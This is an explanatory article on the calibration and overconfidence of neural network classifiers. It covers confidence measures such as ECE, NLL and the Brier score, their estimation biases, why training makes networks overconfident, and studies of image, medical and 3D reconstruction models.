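# Calibration and overconfidence in Bayesian and deterministic neural networks

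## What does it mean for a network's confidence to be right?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as skin lesions into benign and malignant. It gives a probability with each answer, which people or other software use to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or hand the case to an expert. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are right. Out of a hundred answers given with 80% probability, about eighty should be correct. If only sixty are, the classifier is overconfident, and anyone who relies on the 80% runs more risk than they think.

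The idea of calibration is older than modern neural networks. Meteorologists have scored probability forecasts at least since Glenn Brier's 1950 paper, and much of the theory still comes from their work. In machine learning, a large part of the debate is about whether Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible versions of a network, fix the overconfidence of ordinary ones. The answer depends on how calibration is defined and measured, and measuring it is much harder than the definition suggests.

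### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and toad into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.84, is its confidence. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the prediction as cat but raises the confidence to 0.98. The prediction depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence also depends on the logits' sizes, so a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to one, so one has to check against data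 whether predictions made with 0.98 confidence are right 98% of the time.

A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives the same confidence every time for the same input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The distribution given the training data is called the posterior, and practitioners can only approximate it for all but very small networks. To make a prediction, the network averages the softmax probabilities from each setting of the weights, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the Bayesian model average. If three equally probable settings give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, the averaged probability is 0.76.

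The reason for averaging is the distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a posterior over weights expresses a form of epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, while a single probabilistic network can already express the ambiguity of the outcome for a given input. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what one measures. Henning (2026) gives the example of a coin flip in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Without measurements of the throw, 50/50 is the best available forecast and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the throw is measured, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining problem is the epistemic one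 of learning the physics.

A confidence of 0.5 may come from an input that is a toss-up even after a million similar examples (aleatoric uncertainty), or from one unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more labels helps only with epistemic uncertainty. Calibration does not distinguish the two, because it measures only whether the overall confidence matches how often predictions are right.

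### The condition, and its stronger versions

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition in the form most later work uses. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a network is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

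A network is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive confidence $p$, it predicts the correct class for a share $p$. This condition applies to groups of predictions, so a group at 0.80 can satisfy it while mixing easy cases that are nearly always right with hard ones that are right half the time. The condition also depends on the population of inputs. A network can meet it on one hospital's scans and fail it on another's, which is an example of distribution shift.

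The condition also concerns only the top class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) defines stronger versions. Class-wise calibration requires that, for each class, the inputs given probability 0.1 for that class belong to it 10% of the time. Multi-class calibration applies to the whole vector of probabilities, so among the inputs that receive (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the three classes must make up 10%, 20% and 70%. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The top-class condition checks only the 50%, although the patient has more reason to care about the 10%. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2019 that most calibration papers measured only the top class.

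For regression, where the outcome is a number such as a blood glucose level, the usual counterpart is coverage. The network gives an interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$ at a nominal level, say 90%, and the intervals have the right coverage if

$$P\big(l(X) \le Y \le u(X)\big) = 0.9.$$

If only 75 in 100 of a network's 90% intervals contain the outcome, the intervals are too narrow and the network is overconfident. However, correct coverage is easy to achieve without distinguishing between patients. Giving every patient the same interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past outcomes, covers 90% of new patients from the same population. Reports of coverage should therefore include the width of the intervals. Classifiers can also be well calibrated without distinguishing between cases.

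### Measuring it: one example with 1,000 predictions

Confidence is continuous, so a finite test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against confidence. Points for a calibrated network lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident network fall below it. As Guo and colleagues point out, the basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. A large dip may therefore come from only a few predictions.

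The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bin. The maximum calibration error (MCE) takes the largest single gap instead, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

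Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Errors implied by the confidence | Errors made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 752 | 94% | 0.05 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 0.10 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 23 | 46% | 0.09 | 22.5 | 27 |

Accuracy is 88% and mean confidence is about 94%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0595. Because every group is overconfident, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. The MCE is 0.10 and comes from the predictions with confidence 0.80.

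Neither number shows at which confidence levels the network is most overconfident. At 0.80 it makes one and a half times as many errors as its confidence implies, while at 0.99 it makes six times as many (48 instead of the expected 8), even though the gap in percentage points is the smallest of the three. A hospital that accepted every answer above 0.95 without review would let through 40% of all the network's mistakes while expecting almost none. Gaps in percentage points therefore understate overconfidence near certainty, where people are most likely to stop checking.

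Two other measures avoid bins altogether. Both are proper scoring rules, scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the class that turned out to be true. It is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. A true class at 0.99 costs 0.01; a true class at 0.01 costs 4.6. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. For a yes-or-no event with forecast $F$ and outcome $Y$ (1 or 0), it is $E[(F-Y)^2]$, and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, gives its classical split in compact form:

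$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid F]\big)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{E\big[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely, and higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a small value is good, despite its name. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that every strictly proper score, including the NLL, splits into these three terms for any finite number of classes.

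In the example, the event is "the prediction is right" and the forecast is the network's confidence. Uncertainty is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, resolution is 0.0166 and reliability is 0.0039, for a Brier score of 0.0929. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that a forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. This forecast meets that condition, so the network's confidence helps show which answers to trust, even though the network is overconfident.

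The measured effect of overconfidence depends on the score. The network's Brier score is 0.0929, better than the 0.1056 of a forecast that attaches 0.88 to every answer, and miscalibration cancels less than a quarter of the gain from resolution. Its NLL for the same event is 0.360, barely better than the forecast's 0.367. Correcting the network's three confidence levels to 0.94, 0.70 and 0.46 would lower its NLL to 0.308, so overconfidence cancels almost nine tenths of the potential advantage, mostly through the 48 errors made at 0.99. Ovadia and colleagues note that the NLL can overemphasise extreme probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Where a confident mistake would do serious harm, the NLL is arguably the better guide because it penalises such mistakes more heavily.

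### Where the calibration error misleads

Forecasting 0.88 for every answer gives an ECE of exactly zero, compared with 0.0595 for the network, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. Similarly, Pavlovic observes that in a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has no calibration error. Stating the base rates is always calibrated, but it gives no information about individual cases. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a low value means little unless accuracy and a proper score are also reported.

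Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, catalogued further flaws in ECE, which later statistical work has tried to repair. The most visible is that ECE depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five equal bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if the only prediction on a boundary, at 0.70, goes into the upper bin. Real test sets are much larger, but modern networks put most of their predictions close to 1, so one or two bins often hold nearly all of them and the rest are almost empty.

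Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out in a wide bin. For example, suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 predictions at 0.91, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 0.99, of which 46 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points in each group. Kumar and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, and they constructed cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found underestimation in practice. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the measured error was about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

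Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so chance fluctuations add to the sum instead of cancelling out. In the example, 50 predictions at 0.55 from a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap of nearly 0.06 by chance, so the observed 0.09 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The gap at 0.99 is much stronger evidence because, with 800 predictions, it is about fourteen standard errors wide. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated network, with confidences modelled on those of a real image classifier, and computing the ECE a million times on samples of 200. The estimates were systematically too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to show with a small test set that a network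 is well calibrated.

Binned ECE can therefore err in either direction, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) still lists both errors as ones any estimate must account for. These errors can affect which correction method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on ten trained networks, with three correction methods to choose from for each. Standard ECE selected the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the networks, and their own version of ECE did so for seven. Their version puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Kumar and colleagues favoured an older correction from meteorology that subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin. For the squared calibration error of a model with $B$ distinct output values, it reduces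 the number of test cases needed from order $B$ to order $\sqrt{B}$.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a result that no estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every distribution of data. If a model's outputs fill some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there are distributions on which its average estimate of the squared calibration error is wrong by about 0.125 or more, even with a larger test set. In these distributions, the true frequency jumps about between neighbouring forecast values. Good estimates are possible when the frequency varies smoothly, as it normally does.

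The rankECE measure estimates squared calibration error without bins. It sorts the predictions by forecast probability, subtracts each forecast from its outcome, multiplies neighbouring differences and averages the products. For a calibrated model, neighbouring differences are unrelated, so the products average out to zero. Where the model forecasts too high, both differences tend to be negative, making their product positive. In expectation, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. If the miscalibration varies smoothly, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the size of the test set.

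*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to part of the test data and measures how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. If no correction can improve the score, there is no calibration error. An imperfect correction improves the score by less than the best one would, so the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true error. It can be split into an overconfident and an underconfident part. On tasks built from 176 real two-class models, with calibration errors treated as known, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, against 13 to 34% for the held-out variants. The known errors, with a median of only 0.012, were themselves estimated by another model, so these percentages are approximate. Published differences of a percentage point between two methods are about as large as the bias in the usual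 way of measuring calibration error, so they are weak evidence unless the bins and sample size were the same and the test set was large.

Even an accurate estimate of the ECE can hide poor calibration in a small group, because the ECE is an average. In the earlier example of 800 predictions at 0.99 with 48 errors, suppose that 20 of the predictions concern a rare disease and half of those are wrong. The other 780 then have 38 errors and an accuracy of 95%. The ECE is 0.0595 whether the errors fall this way or evenly, yet predictions about the rare disease made with 0.99 confidence are right only half the time. Nixon and colleagues found similarly uneven errors in practice. On ImageNet, a correction that pooled all classes cut a network's ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error for each class and then averaged, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Most of the apparent improvement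 came from errors in different classes offsetting one another. A deployer who cares about a particular group of cases has to measure calibration for that group separately, and if the group is rare, the small-sample bias is large again.

### When annotators disagree about the right answer

So far we have assumed that each input has one true class. Often the "true" class is a majority vote among human annotators, which discards their disagreement. For example, a 7–3 vote among dermatologists produces the same label as a 10–0 vote.

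Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared two versions of the ECE for data on which annotators disagree. One used the majority label, and the other used labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes, averaged over 100 draws. The second version compares the network's confidence with how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with its prediction. The researchers tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a single fitted number, on a small artificial data set with one ambiguous cluster, where 70% of labels belonged to one class and 30% to another. The correction reduced the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against the drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

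In the ambiguous cluster, the majority label is always the same class, so fitting the network to majority labels pushes its confidence toward 1, even though the share of annotators who agree is 0.7.

Real annotations show the same pattern. CIFAR-10H supplies about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. A network corrected on majority labels had an error of 4.29% against the annotators' votes, and fitting the same correction to the full distribution of votes reduced this to about 1.5%. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the same change reduced one language model's error from 10.55% to about 3%. In both cases, the model was still overconfident after the standard correction. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did no better than the simple one, so the fault lies in the labels. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label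 per image worked as well as using all 51, because across thousands of images single labels preserve the rate of disagreement that majority voting removes.

The result is solid for these two data sets. Tao and colleagues also report gains on two sets of skin images, but there they generated the annotators' disagreement from a model of how dermatologists confuse conditions, so the medical evidence is weaker. Experiments also can't settle whether human opinion is the right target. Pavlovic describes a stricter standard from earlier work, which requires the network's probabilities to match the spread of human opinion on every input. That makes sense where opinion is all there is, as with whether a comment is offensive. But a biopsy can establish what a skin lesion is, and a network whose confidence matches the division among dermatologists looking at a photograph may still be wrong about how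 often such a lesion is malignant.

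## Why can an accurate network be overconfident?

Most classifiers learn by minimising the NLL on a training set. Because the NLL is a proper scoring rule, a network that reached the lowest possible NLL with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly. After that, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. Its confidence then also rises on new inputs, some of which it still misclassifies.

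### How confidence keeps rising after the training errors are gone

Suppose there are two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other one. Softmax gives the true class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the loss on one example is

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

A positive margin means the prediction is right. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.0001 at a margin of 9. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it. A network can scale up every margin at once by multiplying its last-layer weights by a number above one, which doesn't change the predicted classes. While the network still misclassifies some training examples, this also raises the loss on those examples, and for badly misclassified ones the loss grows about as fast as the logits. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the training loss no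 longer limits how large the logits can grow.

Suppose this network classifies 95% of a test set correctly, with every margin 3 in absolute value, and we compare it with a copy whose logits are three times as large.

| | Margins of size 3 | Margins of size 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Training NLL | 0.049 | 0.0001 |
| Test accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence | 0.953 | 0.9999 |
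| Test NLL | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Errors implied by the confidence, per 10,000 test cases | 474 | 1 |
| Errors made, per 10,000 test cases | 500 | 500 |

Both versions give the same answers, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The first is almost perfectly calibrated. In the second, the training loss is close to zero, but the test NLL has more than doubled, and the entire increase comes from the 5% of cases that are wrong.

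If a share $a$ of the predictions is right and all margins have size $m$, the average loss is $a\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-a)\log(1+e^{m})$. Its slope with respect to $m$ is $p - a$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the confidence, so the loss falls with $m$ while confidence is below accuracy and rises once confidence exceeds it. On the test set, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. On the training set, accuracy is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In this sense, the NLL calibrates the network to the training set.

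In practice, logits don't grow without limit, because the slope of the loss approaches zero as confidence approaches 1. At a margin of 9, the slope is about −0.0001. The logits' final size depends on how long training lasts and what else limits the weights, so training choices strongly affect calibration.

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, describe the same problem within a single batch of training examples. Suppose one example is wrong at a confidence of 0.99 and the rest are right at nearly 1. The wrong example is evidence that very high confidence is unreliable, but the NLL treats each example separately and keeps pushing confidence in the correct ones towards 1. The researchers proposed a penalty that compares examples in pairs and so lowers confidence in the correct ones. They point out that even this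 penalty can't prevent overfitting if training accuracy reaches 100%. The training results then contain no sign of overconfidence, so the penalty pushes confidence up, as the NLL does.

### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a prominent research question by comparing an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network was LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) from the 1990s. The newer one was a 110-layer ResNet, also convolutional. The ResNet was far more accurate, with a test error of 27.8% against LeNet's 44.9%, but its ECE was 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks typically well calibrated on two-class tasks.

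The ResNet's probabilities were still better overall, with an NLL of 1.50 against LeNet's 1.66. Its higher accuracy outweighed its worse calibration, though by less than one would expect from the error rates alone.

A network can have a low ECE on an easy task even when it is close to certain about nearly everything. If a classifier is overconfident throughout, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, and the two are equal when its confidence is always 1. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's ECE was 59% of its error rate, and LeNet's was 11%. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten classes, the ResNet's ECE was only 4.6%, but that was 74% of its 6.2% error rate.

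Guo and colleagues then varied four features of the networks, one at a time:

- **Depth.** With 64 filters in each layer, ResNets with more layers had a much higher ECE.
- **Width.** With the depth fixed at 14 layers, ECE also grew with the number of filters per layer. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network to make training faster and more stable. Adding it to a six-layer network raised accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates.
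- **Weight decay.** This shrinks the weights a little at every training step. For the 110-layer ResNet, more of it improved calibration, and calibration went on improving well after accuracy had passed its best point.

The weight decay result fits the mechanism most directly, since smaller weights generally mean smaller logits. It also shows that the most accurate setting may not be the best calibrated. Developers who tune only for accuracy will tend to use too little weight decay for good calibration.

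The same researchers followed a ResNet through its training on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test NLL dropped immediately. The NLL then rose again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its predicted classes improved. The usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest error would therefore select a network from this overconfident period.

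Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim that depth or batch normalization causes miscalibration. Such networks also fit their training data faster and more completely, and the experiments did not separate the effect of architecture from the effect of fit. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the logits are too large, because temperature scaling, which changes only the logits' size, removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100.

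In *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) came closer to a causal test by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the size of the logits. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over five runs, using a penalty on the squared size of the logits.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Typical logit size |
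|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 14.0% | 1.31 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 with penalty | 75.8% | 5.5% | 1.07 | 10.6 |
| VGG-16 | 72.0% | 16.9% | 1.40 | 23.0 |
| VGG-16 with penalty | 72.7% | 10.8% | 1.31 | 9.3 |

In both the ResNet and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, smaller logits came with a much lower ECE and slightly higher accuracy, so their accuracy did not depend on their overconfidence. Logit size doesn't fully explain differences in ECE, however. Without the penalty, VGG-16 had a higher ECE than the ResNet, even though its logits were about half as large.

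Joo and Chung also found that weight decay is a crude way to get the same effect. Raising it to ten times the usual rate improved the test NLL and calibration, but at thirty times the usual rate, the weights collapsed to zero and the network learned nothing.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

The explanation so far has relied on networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that overconfidence can arise without this. They studied logistic regression, which is equivalent to a two-class network with a single layer, under favorable conditions. The data came from a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$, and there were many more examples ($n$) than weights ($d$).

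Let $\hat f(x)$ be the fitted probability of class 1. The theorem concerns the limit in which $n$ and $d$ both grow with the ratio $d/n$ fixed at a small value. For every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the gap

$$p - P\big(Y = 1 \mid \hat f(X) = p\big)$$

is then positive, and it is roughly proportional to $d/n$. More data per weight shrinks the overconfidence without changing its direction.

The proof compares the fitted weights $\hat w$ with the true ones. Fitting to a finite sample turns $\hat w$ away from $w_\star$ by some angle $\theta$, and it typically makes $\hat w$ too long. When inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the fitted logit is $z$, the true logit is distributed as

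$$\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot z \;+\; \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta \cdot Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise. The first term is smaller than $z$, so the true probability is on average closer to one half than the fitted one. The noise in the second term lowers it further, because the logistic curve flattens out at high probabilities and a downward error in the logit costs more than an upward error gains. As an example, let the true weights have length 1 and the fitted ones be 10% too long and 20 degrees off. When the fitted model gives 0.90, the true frequency is about 0.86.

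Bai and colleagues found the predicted overconfidence in simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was also overconfident when they ran it on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10. These inputs were not normally distributed and the model was only an approximation, so the effect seems to extend beyond the assumptions of the proof.

In classical statistics, where the number of weights stays fixed as the data set grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Systematic overconfidence appears when the number of weights is a noticeable fraction of the number of examples, which is arguably the more realistic case. If the model has enough weights to separate the training classes perfectly, the fitted weights grow without limit, as in the two-class example above.

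The theorem covers only models without regularisation, meaning weight decay and other restraints on fitting. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights would usually reduce the error. They also produced underconfidence by replacing the logistic curve with one that bends the other way near the middle, but the effect was weak and limited to probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. In unregularised models of this kind, overconfidence is therefore the normal result of estimating many weights from limited data, while strong underconfidence needs another cause.

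### Newer networks that are well calibrated or underconfident

Larger and more accurate networks are not always more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that overconfidence had not kept growing after 2017. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer (ViT), neither of which uses convolutions. ViT applies the architecture behind language models to patches of an image.

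Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In one pair of ViTs, the larger network had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.010 and 19.4% for the smaller one. Under severe distribution shift, the larger networks were better calibrated in most families.

Part of the supposed conflict between accuracy and calibration may come from how calibration is measured. Among versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with error rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Small-sample bias in the ECE is larger for less accurate networks, so using many bins makes their calibration look worse.

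Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite of the 2017 pattern in a later generation of networks. They compared three older networks (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. All three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was roughly 77%. The ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.038.

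An ECE of 0.094 is poor whether a network is underconfident or overconfident, but an underconfident network sends too many correct answers for review, while an overconfident one lets too many wrong answers through. Underconfidence was also easy to correct on familiar data, where temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 but the ViT's only to 0.021.

Hekler and colleagues also tested calibration under distribution shift, using 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity) and two sets of new photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure, while ImageNet-A contains images chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

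The newer networks started out underconfident, and shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the gap between the two narrowed. The networks hadn't become better at recognising unfamiliar images. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and a confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers accuracy by 15 points and confidence by 8. The gap shrinks from nine points to two. If a correction had first raised confidence to 86%, the same shift would have left the network about seven points overconfident.

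Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary ImageNet raised EVA's ECE on corrupted images by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. More elaborate corrections also worsened EVA's calibration, even on ImageNet-V2, whereas they still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 and worsened it only on ImageNet-A. After correction, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift, so these results are no reason to go back to the older designs.

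### The medical results, and overconfidence in 3D reconstruction

Hekler and colleagues repeated the comparison on four kinds of medical images, fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet for each task. The data sets ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans, with chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions in between. This time the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four tasks. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including the two that had improved under shift on ImageNet. Temperature scaling helped about as much on the skin images as on ImageNet, but less on the other three tasks.

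The researchers concluded that the networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from their architectures. A hospital that chose ConvNeXt for its underconfidence on ImageNet would therefore have no guarantee that the network would stay underconfident after further training on the hospital's scans.

Overconfidence also persists in recent systems outside classification. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested seven networks that turn photographs into 3D geometry. For each pixel, these networks give a position and a number called confidence. The number is not a probability. During training it serves as a weight $C$ on the position error $e$, in a loss of the form

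$$C\,e - \alpha \log C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. For a given error, the loss is lowest at $C = \alpha/e$, so $\alpha/C$ can serve as an estimate of the error. Across 13 data sets, the real error was typically 2.4 times this estimate. For the five networks trained directly on measured or rendered geometry, intervals meant to contain 90% of the errors typically contained between 29% and 71%, depending on the network. The mismatch was largest where confidence was highest. Confidence was still useful for ranking, since pixels with higher confidence did tend to have smaller errors.

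These networks have no logits that could grow without limit, so the two-class mechanism can't be the cause. To test whether training had stopped too early, Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for one of the networks, DUSt3R. It was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames. They also resumed training of the released DUSt3R on a data set from its original training. The real error fell from 2.79 to 1.10 times the estimate after about 300 updates, then stayed close to that level. Training longer would not have helped with new scenes, since the loss had already made the confidence nearly calibrated on the training data.

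As in logistic regression, confidence matched the errors on the training data, but errors on new data were larger. Other causes also contributed, such as the way training rescaled the geometry, which accounted for more than half of one network's overconfidence on one data set. UniDepth v2, which predicts its own error directly, was instead underconfident, overestimating that error by a factor of 3 to 34.

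### Which training choices explain the difference?

The best-tested explanation for underconfident classifiers is label smoothing, a change to the training targets. Ordinary training gives the true class a target of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes away a small share $\lambda$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the true class gets

$$1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

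With two classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is 0.95. The training loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.94, even if every training example is classified correctly, and larger margins increase it. If margins on new data are the same size, a network that is right 95% of the time will be calibrated, one that is right 99% of the time will be underconfident, and one that is right 85% of the time will still be overconfident. The confidence depends on $\lambda$, which the developer chose before the test accuracy was known.

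Minderer and colleagues tested this by training the same network on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing always gave a lower ECE than none, and the best amount depended on how badly the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had shifted the overall level of confidence without making it more informative. In the same study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident and seemed to improve under shift, as ConvNeXt and EVA later did.

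*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) extended the evidence to 420 networks and eight tasks, four with everyday or wildlife images and four with medical ones, under realistic shifts such as a change of scanner. Some networks were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which adds a penalty for concentrated probabilities to the loss. Without later correction, these networks had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, it was half that of ordinary training, at similar accuracy. However, calibration on familiar data was often worse. After a correction such as temperature scaling, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one, which agrees with the finding that these methods mostly change the overall level of confidence.

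The evidence on pretraining seems contradictory. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks adapted from large pretrained models were clearly better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and after a further test they attributed this to pretraining rather than size. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and found that the smaller version's ECE after temperature scaling barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

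One of the two studies compared pretraining with no pretraining, often on tasks with limited data, while the other compared different amounts of pretraining before further training on all of ImageNet. The result for logistic regression suggests that pretraining may help most when the task has few examples for each weight, but neither study tested that explanation.

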